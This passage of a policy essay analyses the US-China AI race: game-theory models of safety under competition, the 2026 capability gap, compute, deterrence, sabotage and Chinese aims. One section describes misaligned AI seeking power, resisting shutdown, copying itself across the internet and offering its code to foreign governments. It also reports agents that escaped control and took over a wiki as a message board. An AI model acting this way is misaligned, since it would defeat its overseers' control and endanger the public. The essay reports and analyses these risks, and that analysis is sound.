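4. The runner-up stops competing when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e.

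The leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It gives the highest stable level of safety, but lower levels can also be stable, because once both teams have cut their precautions, the leader can't restore its own without losing the race.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.9, safety falls to 0.33 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%, because enmity has more than doubled while the lead has grown by only half. The bigger lead would make the world safer only if enmity stayed below 0.6.

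Anthropic is therefore right that a bigger lead increases safety if enmity stays the same. But the enmity in step 3 is only the runner-up's, meaning how much China would hate to see America win, and America's feelings about China don't affect the result. If the security dilemma makes China more fearful as the American lead grows, China's enmity will grow with the lead. A policy that lengthens the lead in a way that frightens China could then leave everyone less safe. A policy that lengthens it quietly, such as better security at American labs, would be more likely to help.

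A large enough lead would let America take every precaution and still win. In this model, a lead of 1 equals the time a team would save by dropping all precautions. If that were ten months, a 12-month lead would allow complete safety at any enmity up to 1. If it were five years, a 12-month lead would be only 0.2, and enmity would matter a great deal. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

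More teams usually raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.6 and enmity is 0.9, the average chance of disaster is 78% with two teams and 89% with five. Knowledge can also raise the risk. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance would be 67%. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads decide the winner. Otherwise, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, which reduces the danger by more than it increases when other rivals learn that they are close.

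*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the lead together with a choice to race or pause. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the formulas. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

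When the two countries are level, the formulas give three ranges, using the paper's low setting for uncertainty:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a trust dilemma, and a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- If C is above 8.9, both pause, even without trust.

If winning matters less, so that a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty also lowers them, to about 0.8 and 2.2. This uncertainty is about how well capability predicts the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas.

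A lead has a stranger effect. The table shows what the same formulas give when the winner takes everything and C is 2.

| Size of the lead | Stable outcome | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | Leader pauses, other country races | About 6% |

Racing adds the equivalent of 0.15 to a country's capability. If one country leads by 0.1, the other can overtake it by racing, and has more to gain from breaking a mutual pause than if the two were level, so the pause collapses and both race. A lead of 0.2 is bigger than the gain from racing, so the leader can pause and still be more likely to win, though its chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%.

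In this example, a middling lead is worse than a small or a large one. If a catastrophe were a little worse, with C at 3, a mutual pause would survive a lead of 0.1. Throughout the model, though, a lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the other country less willing.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found a similar split in an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In it, 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and each unsafe move raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead, and players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had.

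The effect of being ahead was weak and appeared clearly in only some of the statistical tests, which the researchers had not planned in advance. Players also risked only their own losses, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both sides. Still, the result suggests that one player's lead may make the other less careful. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. If a careless runner-up could also cause a catastrophe, a lead might increase the overall danger even if it made the leader safer.

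Competition among its own companies can also keep a leading country from slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI labs that race through the final stretch to superhuman AI in 18 months. If a common rule set one pace for all three, they would take 69 months. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the reasoning suggests that America could use a lead over China to improve safety only by slowing its companies together.

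### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement between models comes from the payoffs they assume. Players have more reason to race when the prize for winning is large and less when the possible catastrophe is terrible, so a reader who knows what a modeller believes about the prize and the catastrophe can often guess the result. The mathematics is still useful for working out how large the prize must be to outweigh the risk of catastrophe, or the reverse.

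The models also differ in what holding back means. In *The Manhattan Trap*, it means nobody builds superintelligence. In RAND's model and the one by Roussel and colleagues, somebody always wins, and holding back only makes the winner's AI safer. Those two models leave out N, the outcome in which no country dominates, unless the prize for winning is small. They therefore show that a country could reasonably hold back even if it knew somebody would eventually win.

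Verification matters most in the trust dilemma, where a government that can see its rival holding back has no reason to race. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same information would not change the government's decision, because racing is better whatever the rival does. Verification can help if the game is repeated, as in RAND's version, and the countries can punish cheating in later rounds.

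Most of these models assume that both governments see the situation the same way, and the result can change if they don't. Suppose America takes catastrophe seriously, so its payoffs are those of the stag hunt, while China doesn't, so its payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. China then races whatever America does, and America's best reply is to race too, though it would have been willing to hold back with a partner that shared its fears. One unworried government is therefore enough to produce a race, whichever of the two it is.

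Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing and that a pause is therefore becoming more realistic. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists, American opinion polls, an American executive order, and a summit in Britain at which 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks. Most of this comes from America and its allies, so it is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders believe, and a payoff table cannot provide better evidence.

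A payoff table also doesn't show who is making the choice. Roussel and colleagues admit that they treat each country as one rational player, although an American president has to win elections and may care more about the next four years than about the distant future. Companies, armies and ministries each have their own stakes. A country could be in a stag hunt while the people who decide its policy are in a prisoner's dilemma with their domestic rivals. Leaders also act on what they think the other side is doing, so two governments that would both prefer to hold back will race if each wrongly believes the other has already started.

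## Whether the leading country would come to dominate

The game theory models mostly assume a fixed prize for the winner. Whether that prize includes dominance depends on technology and war, and the winner might not come to dominate even if both countries race as hard as they can.

### How a small lead could grow

The case for the dominance claim has four steps:

1. One country's AI becomes good enough to do most of the work of improving AI.
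2. That country's research speeds up, and its advantage over the others grows.
3. It uses the better AI to develop weapons, defences or hacking tools that its rivals can't match.
4. It puts them into service before its rivals catch up, and their nuclear weapons no longer deter it.

Bostrom argues that whether the leader would come to dominate depends on how long the jump to superintelligence takes compared with how far behind the runner-up is. If the jump takes a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. With the same gap, both would be making the jump at the same time for most of its length if it took ten years.

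Some advocates think the gap could then become permanent. Brose, whom Thiessen quoted, spoke of "losing a lead that is never recoverable". The Washington Examiner's *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* contains much the same warning.

But self-improvement doesn't by itself make a lead longer. Suppose China follows exactly the same path as America, eight months later. Chinese research also speeds up when it reaches the same stage, so China stays eight months behind. What changes is how much eight months are worth. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader

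2^(L/d)

times as capable as the follower. With an eight-month lead, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every eight months, and 256 times as capable if it doubles every month. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, said something similar about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. He thought it was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

A lead could therefore become decisive without getting any longer. It wouldn't be permanent if progress eventually levelled off, because the follower would reach the same level eight months later. To lengthen its lead, the leader needs another advantage, most likely more computing power, or compute. Anthropic argues that a lab with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods, and that this effect will strengthen as AI does more of the research.

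In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) roughly estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speed-up is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't split all their work into parts that run at once. At 1.9 times the speed, an American lab would make as much progress in a year as a Chinese lab makes in almost 23 months, adding nearly 11 months to its lead.

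American labs have had far more compute for years, yet their lead hasn't grown like that. AI may have become useful enough only recently for the effect to show, or Chinese labs may have cancelled it out by copying American work and using their own compute more efficiently. The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts, and the measured gap is the best place to look for evidence for either.

### The gap in 2026

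To say that a Chinese model is eight months behind usually means that it does about as well as the best American model of eight months earlier. Most of the estimates made this way are close together:

- The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.
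- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
- Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models, which anyone can download, at four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reported.
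- Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagreed, responding to Kimi K3 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

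Hacking matters more to the dominance claim than the average of all tests, because it is one of the quickest ways to turn a better model into power over another state. Kimi K3 did worse at hacking. CAISI and its British counterpart tested it together and found it significantly below the best recent models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI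 gap with US*, 2026). These figures use different measures, so they don't form a trend. Percentage gaps also shrink when scores bunch near the top of a test. A model that gets 94% of the questions right is only three points behind one that gets 97%, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

Most recently, on 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen Chinese models' lag to as much as nine months. That is still well within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023, so it wouldn't show that the lead had started to compound.

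Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it hasn't released, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American labs hold models back too, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

America's advantage in compute is much larger than its advantage in models. In late October, Parrack put the compute advantage at about nine to one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had earlier used a ratio of five to one, when Chinese companies were reportedly spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips. In May, Anthropic cited estimates that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those estimates understate the compute available to Chinese labs, because they cover only Huawei's new chips, and the labs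 also buy, smuggle and rent American ones.

According to the AI Futures Project, America has five times China's compute but a lead of only three to six months because many companies share America's compute. By its estimate, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced AI compute, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China pooled its compute in one project and America didn't, China might catch up or move ahead. By Parrack's ratio, a project that used all of China's compute would match an American lab that used about 11% of America's.

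### How followers catch up

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's AI progress, which people tend to treat as a single quantity, into a homegrown part and an American-derived part. The homegrown part comes from Chinese chips, talent and data. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. America can do something about the American-derived part, but the homegrown part would remain even if America stopped every leak.

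Much of the trailing labs' progress may be homegrown. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Labs with less compute can stay close to the leaders by using it more efficiently, as DeepSeek did when it came near OpenAI's results on some tests with a fraction of the training compute.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so rivals could not distil a lab's best model if the lab kept it for its own research. A fast jump to superintelligence might happen almost entirely inside such a lab. Distillation would then be less useful for catching up, a condition the dominance claim depends on.

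Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or the methods behind it, and he thinks American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. But stealing a model would not give China the chips to improve it as fast as an American lab could. Parrack's figure of 1.9 implies that an American lab that lost an eight-month lead overnight would regain it in about nine months, as long as nobody stole the next model too.

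Even some people who are very worried about China doubt that being first is enough. An article in the Daily Caller (2025) urged America to give up its strategy of innovating first and defend its own market instead, arguing that China copies new technology and sells it more cheaply however hard America tries to protect it.

### How quickly armies can use new AI

Anthropic expects armies to deploy new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years". Jeff Ding replies in ChinAI that general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, have never spread that fast. He studied more than ten of them for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons.

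Ding accepts that self-improving AI could be different, but he points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which the AI could work well. An army would have to make changes like these across hundreds of thousands of people.

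This is good evidence about technologies that people have to install and learn, but weaker evidence about AI that could do much of the installing itself, and about attacks that need little reorganisation. A few specialists with a model that finds software flaws could break into a power grid while the rest of the army was still using old equipment.

Slow adoption also limits dominance less directly than it seems to. Suppose a new capability takes each army some time to put into service. The leader then has it to itself for

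L + (follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time),

where L is the lead in months. If both armies take ten years, the leader still has L months alone with the capability, only a decade later. What slow adoption does is make small differences in speed matter more. With an eight-month lead, a country that takes ten years to adopt a technology loses its advantage to one that takes nine, and the follower has it in service four months earlier. If adoption takes ten weeks, the same 10% difference is worth only a week.

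JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American government as betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and the Chinese government as betting that adoption and scale will matter more. Ding doubts that China is ahead on adoption. Businesses there use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that the Chinese army and civilian industry share technology less efficiently than their American counterparts. If he is right, China would gain less power from a lead in models than America would from an equal lead.

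### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A country that can destroy its rival's cities in retaliation is very hard to dominate. Some analysts fear that AI could end that protection by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argued in 2025 that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

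The defence would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 500 warheads and its rival can destroy or intercept each one with 99% reliability. On average, five get through. To have even a 90% chance of stopping all of them, the rival needs a reliability of about 99.98%. It also needs to be confident of that figure without having tested the system in a real war.

That calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders could disable many at once, and better AI might help an attacker most with this kind of attack. Rendall and colleagues add that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument is therefore weaker if one country alone has superintelligence than if the leading country is a year ahead with AI somewhat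 better than today's.

The leading country might also end up in a war instead of dominating. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified.

### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

A country that is behind in AI could still keep the leader from dominating by sabotaging its projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country dominance, using methods that range from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter countries from trying to dominate, and they call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutually assured destruction.

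Rendall and colleagues cite several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably won't work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes the scheme would need before it could deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would do more damage, but could start a nuclear war.

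A saboteur has to notice the project in time, reach it, and be willing to face retaliation. If the chances of meeting these conditions were 70%, 50% and 50%, sabotage would succeed less than a fifth of the time. That might be enough to worry the leading country, but a government that feared permanent subjugation would not want to rely on those odds.

Sabotage would be more useful against a small lead than a large one, since it only has to delay the leader by more than the lead. Disabling a data centre for nine months would cancel an eight-month lead but leave most of a two-year lead intact. The leader can use sabotage too, and with better hacking tools it may be more effective. If sabotage kept its rivals from catching up, the leader would meet the first condition of Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage.

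### When no country is in control

All four steps in the case for dominance assume that the leading country keeps control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues explain why it might not. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so an AI with goals its makers didn't intend would have reason to seek both, and to stop people from switching it off. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more.

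An escaped AI might also end its own country's lead. Rendall and colleagues quote the writer Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI sending its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promising to help them dominate the world.

Less dangerous AI has already escaped its makers' control. The Hugging Face incident that alarmed Amodei was one of several in the summer of 2026. Parrack also lists OpenAI agents that took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. None of these incidents came close to defeating a government, but the agents came from a leading lab in the leading country.

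This possibility limits how likely dominance can be. If AI strong enough to defeat every army had a 30% chance of escaping its makers' control, the chance of any country dominating through it would be at most 70%, even if the leader overcame every other obstacle.

### How large a lead would be decisive

Advocates of leading disagree about how large a lead must be to matter. Aschenbrenner thought a few months might be enough, whereas Anthropic considers a lead that small a near tie and wants a year or two. Brose gives no number. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reported that the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch expects whoever has the best models and infrastructure to win both the AI race and the century.

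Sceptics mostly doubt that a lead in AI should be measured in months. Ding would look at how well a country adopts AI over a decade or more. Parrack considers America's lead of a few months in research less important than its compute. He points out that even if the two countries had equally good models, America could run about nine times as many copies. If China put half its compute into research and an American lab matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China ((9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17). That would be a great advantage in defending networks or running an economy, but it would not by itself stop a nuclear missile.

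Whether the leading country would dominate also depends on what it would do with its lead. Eight months might be enough to break into a rival's networks, but hardly enough to build a missile defence for a whole continent. Even an advantage in hacking can shrink as security bugs are fixed. Anthropic reports that developers of the Firefox web browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Those fixes protect Firefox users in China as well as in America.

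### Fast catch-up works in both directions

If followers catch up within months, neither an American nor a Chinese lead will bring dominance. Suppose China pulled six months ahead in 2028. America would have more compute than China has today as a follower, and it could try to copy Chinese models just as China copies American ones. Copying might be harder for America, since Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private. Still, if China can stay close with a ninth of the compute, it is hard to argue that America could never recover from falling behind.

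Someone who fears Chinese dominance has to believe that China can still overtake America and that America could not then retake the lead. Both can be true only if there is some threshold, such as AI automating AI research, after which catching up becomes much harder. Such a threshold may exist. But if it is close, America will probably cross it first, and the main danger for America is then slowing down enough to lose its lead, or having its models stolen. If it is far away, a country that falls behind still has time to recover.

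The threshold can be partly tested. If AI research has begun to compound, the gap should exceed the four to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded, and keep growing even as Chinese labs copy what they can. If the gap stays near seven months through 2027, while AI does a growing share of the research on both sides, the idea of an unrecoverable lead will look much weaker.

A temporary Chinese lead could still do serious harm. China might use a few months with the best hacking tools to steal secrets or plant software in foreign power grids. That risk is a good reason for America to want to stay ahead, and to protect networks in case it doesn't, but such a lead would be far from enough to let China dictate to another major power.

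Fast catch-up also makes Amodei's entente less likely to work. If each advantage lasts about seven months, democracies would have to keep gaining new ones, and a rival that expected to catch up again would have little reason to accept their terms.

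## Whether China is racing, and how far American policy drives it

Followers in AI can catch up within months, so a determined Chinese push might put China in front. Whether China is making such a push, and whether American policy has encouraged it, are empirical questions.

By the definition used so far, China is racing only if it is hurrying for fear that America will be first to build superintelligence, or AI strong enough for dominance. A founder in Hangzhou who wanted to build superintelligence only out of curiosity or for profit would not be racing in this sense, nor would Chinese generals who hurried to match American drones without considering superintelligence.

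### Plans and speeches

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its national AI plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, surpass them in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes the plan as a considerable step towards China's goal of becoming a global technology superpower.

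The plan sets out an ambition to lead and calls for military uses of AI, but its main numerical targets are for industry, such as a core AI sector worth a trillion yuan by 2030. A country could meet that target by selling cameras, translation software and driverless taxis.

The AI+ initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, looks even more like ordinary industrial policy. Its main targets are over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Officials who expected superintelligence to arrive by 2028 and determine who rules the world would have had little reason to focus on device adoption in 2030.

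Chinese leaders have occasionally talked more as if they were in a race. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, told officials to take the development of *tongyong* AI seriously. The word can mean "general", as in artificial general intelligence, or "general-purpose", and outsiders still disagree about which the Politburo meant. Two years later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China's AI should be self-reliant and focused on applications.

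By November 2026 Xi was telling Trump that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its report is the account Beijing wanted people to read and is weak evidence about Chinese aims.

### Money and chips

Actions are harder to fake than speeches. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the country's AI industry a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists this promise among the signs of Chinese ambition. The money was for the whole industry, from chips to robots, and much of it was ordinary finance on which the bank expects a return.

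A month later Alibaba, an online retailer and one of China's biggest AI developers, said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Microsoft was then planning to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in one year.

Low spending doesn't prove low ambition, because export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence of its ambition. A government set on reaching superintelligence first would probably concentrate them in one or two enormous projects, but China's chips are spread among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and many other competing companies. Beijing has the power to merge these efforts and hasn't visibly done so.

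It could have done so in secret, but the data centres would be hard to hide, and so would the sudden disappearance of chips and engineers from well-known companies.

### The heads of Chinese laboratories

Statements by the people who run Chinese labs are the best evidence that someone in China is aiming for superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was artificial general intelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that general intelligence was now certain but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself.

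The following month NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite the report as evidence against their view. It counts against the claim that superintelligence is purely an American obsession.

But neither man described a contest for world power. Liang complained that Chinese companies had spent too long following other people's inventions, and said China should contribute some of its own. His complaint is closer to professional pride than to fear of subjugation. Wu was speaking to potential customers for Alibaba's cloud services, and a seller of computing power has good reason to predict enormous demand for it.

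Chinese companies' ambitions still matter for the build claim. If several of them would pursue superintelligence for money or glory, it may be built in China without a race between governments. Those ambitions matter less for the dominance claim, which holds only if the Chinese state is able and willing to use a company's model to gain power over other countries.

### Military writing

Fear of America is easiest to find in Chinese military writing. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries, admitted that the Chinese army still lagged far behind the world's leading forces, and predicted that "intelligent" warfare was coming. At the 2022 party congress, Xi called for faster work on unmanned and intelligent combat systems.

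In this area China does seem to be racing, in the sense of hurrying because a rival is ahead. It is hurrying to develop drone swarms, faster targeting and software that helps commanders decide. These could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, but they would not let China impose terms on every other major power. Quoting Chinese military writers therefore does not show that China is racing to superintelligence.

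China's army already fears being behind, so if superintelligence came to look like the next step in military AI, the army would want it too. Its present habits make such a change easier, though there is little public sign that it has happened.

### "The most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, is the researcher most closely identified with the view that China isn't racing. He has warned about talk of an AI race since 2018. According to Rendall and colleagues, he concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that American actors almost entirely constructed and promoted the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

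He reached this conclusion by comparing what Western companies and politicians say about China's aims with how people in China describe and develop AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length from what appears to be an earlier version. The argument there is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. The stronger versions of the race narrative come almost exclusively from the West, and they differ in important respects from how China frames the competition. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts Chinese policy, which prioritizes long-term development, with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

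The comparison is a sensible test of the story, because a government can't easily mobilise a country of 1.4 billion people for a goal it never mentions. But it relies on public statements, and Chinese officials say much less in public than American ones do. It also can't establish whether the story is true, since that doesn't depend on who promotes it.

Rendall and colleagues add a test that relies less on statements. The nuclear arms race involved great secrecy and strict controls on technology, and they don't yet see either at that level in AI. Chinese companies have published many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be strange if the models were being treated as weapons.

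Since 2025, China and its labs have taken small steps towards the behaviour that Rendall and colleagues said was missing. Reuters reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, and Chinese labs have begun to keep some of their best models private. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft controls are still much looser than nuclear secrecy, because they don't cover technology that is already public and they promise easier licences for open-source exports.

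A rough calculation with invented inputs illustrates how much confidence this evidence allows. Suppose that someone starts out 30% sure that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, and that the public record (adoption targets, scattered chips, open models) is three times as likely if it isn't racing as if it is. The odds of racing then fall from 3:7 to 1:7, a probability of about 13%. The real factor can't be very large, because a secret programme would leave much the same public record, so the record doesn't justify a probability close to zero.

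As of December 2026, China's government is probably not racing to superintelligence, though some Chinese companies want it for their own reasons. China is competing hard in AI products, openly trying to become self-sufficient in chips, and probably racing in some kinds of military AI.

### Telling reaction from independence

Whether American policy drives Chinese effort is a separate question. In the formula used earlier, China's effort equals b, the effort it would make anyway, plus r times America's effort. The independence claim is that r is zero.

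Most of the evidence concerns American restrictions on China rather than the speed of America's own work, because restrictions have specific dates, while laboratories speed up gradually. The table shows what should have followed each American step if Chinese effort was independent of American policy, and what should have followed if it was strongly reactive.

| American step | If China is independent | If China is reactive |
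|---|---|---|
| No controls yet (before 2018) | Large programmes already exist | Little effort until America applies pressure |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Spending on chips keeps to its earlier trend | Spending rises above the trend |
| Sales of a better chip allowed, December 2025 | China carries on with its own chips as planned | China eases off its own chips |
| Distillation accusations, April and September 2026 | Policy doesn't change | China retaliates or stops talking |
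| Limits on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | Complaints, but no new programmes | New countermeasures or more money for chips |

A single event can affect China's determination and its abilities in opposite directions. As a simplification,

progress = determination × means,

where means are the chips, money and people that China has available. Suppose that controls cut its means by 40% and make its leaders 20% more determined. Progress falls to 1.2 × 0.6, or 72% of what it would have been. If Chinese factories later fill most of the gap, so that China's means are only 10% below what they would have been, progress rises to 1.2 × 0.9, or 108%. The same controls then slow China for some years and speed it up afterwards. With these invented numbers, they slow China only while they cut its means by more than about 17%.

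This is why an American official can point to Chinese models and call the controls a success, while a Chinese official can point to the chip budget and call them a provocation, and both could be right.

### Before October 2022

China's big chip and AI programmes began before the broad American controls on AI chips, as the independence claim predicts.

That order of events doesn't rule out a reaction to America's lead. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that began in China. Late that year the Obama White House published three reports on AI and its importance for research, the economy and security. The Chinese planners who wrote a national strategy in 2017 knew of both. A country can respond to a rival's success as well as to its hostility, and the strategy may have been partly a response to American success.

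American pressure predates the October 2022 controls on AI. In April 2018 Washington cut off American supplies to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which nearly collapsed, and in May 2019 it restricted supplies to Huawei. These actions had already given Beijing good reason to believe that China needed its own chips.

### After the controls

China raised its chip fund in three rounds five years apart, so comparing them can show whether funding jumped. The first round, in 2014, was about 139 billion yuan. The second, in 2019, was about 204 billion, an increase of 47%. The third, in May 2024, was 344 billion, about 15% more than the 300 billion that another 47% increase would have produced.

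The change is in the direction we would expect if China were reacting to American policy. But two earlier rounds are a very weak basis for a trend, and the second came after the shocks to ZTE and Huawei, so the true baseline may be lower and the reaction larger. Chip factories also became more expensive over those years, which would account for part of the increase without any reaction. The fund is also only one source of Chinese support for chips. At most, the figures are evidence of a modest response added to a programme that was already large.

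The controls affected AI developers' methods more clearly than their aims. Liang's investment company had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States stopped their sale to China in October 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had made this weaker chip to comply with the first controls, and the United States banned its sale to China a year after they took effect. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had to get more out of each chip.

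In his 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. His testimony is useful because it contradicts the official line that American controls don't work. It suggests that the controls reduced what DeepSeek could do, but not that they made DeepSeek want general intelligence more than it already did.

Controls on chips also don't restrict one of China's main resources, its AI researchers. In 2022 about 26% of the world's top AI researchers came from China and 28% from the United States, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). If the restrictions lead more Chinese researchers to stay in China, the country gains talent even as it loses access to chips.

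### When America loosened the controls

The times when Washington relaxed its rules are especially informative, because they help show whether China reacts to loosening as it does to tightening. In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed a ban on the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that America wasn't selling China its best chips, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that Chinese officials found the remarks insulting and began discouraging companies from buying the H20.

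That is direct evidence that American words can change Chinese policy, which critics of the race story have long claimed with very little evidence. But the change was to a decision about where to buy chips, and there is no sign that Lutnick's remarks made anyone in Beijing want superintelligence.

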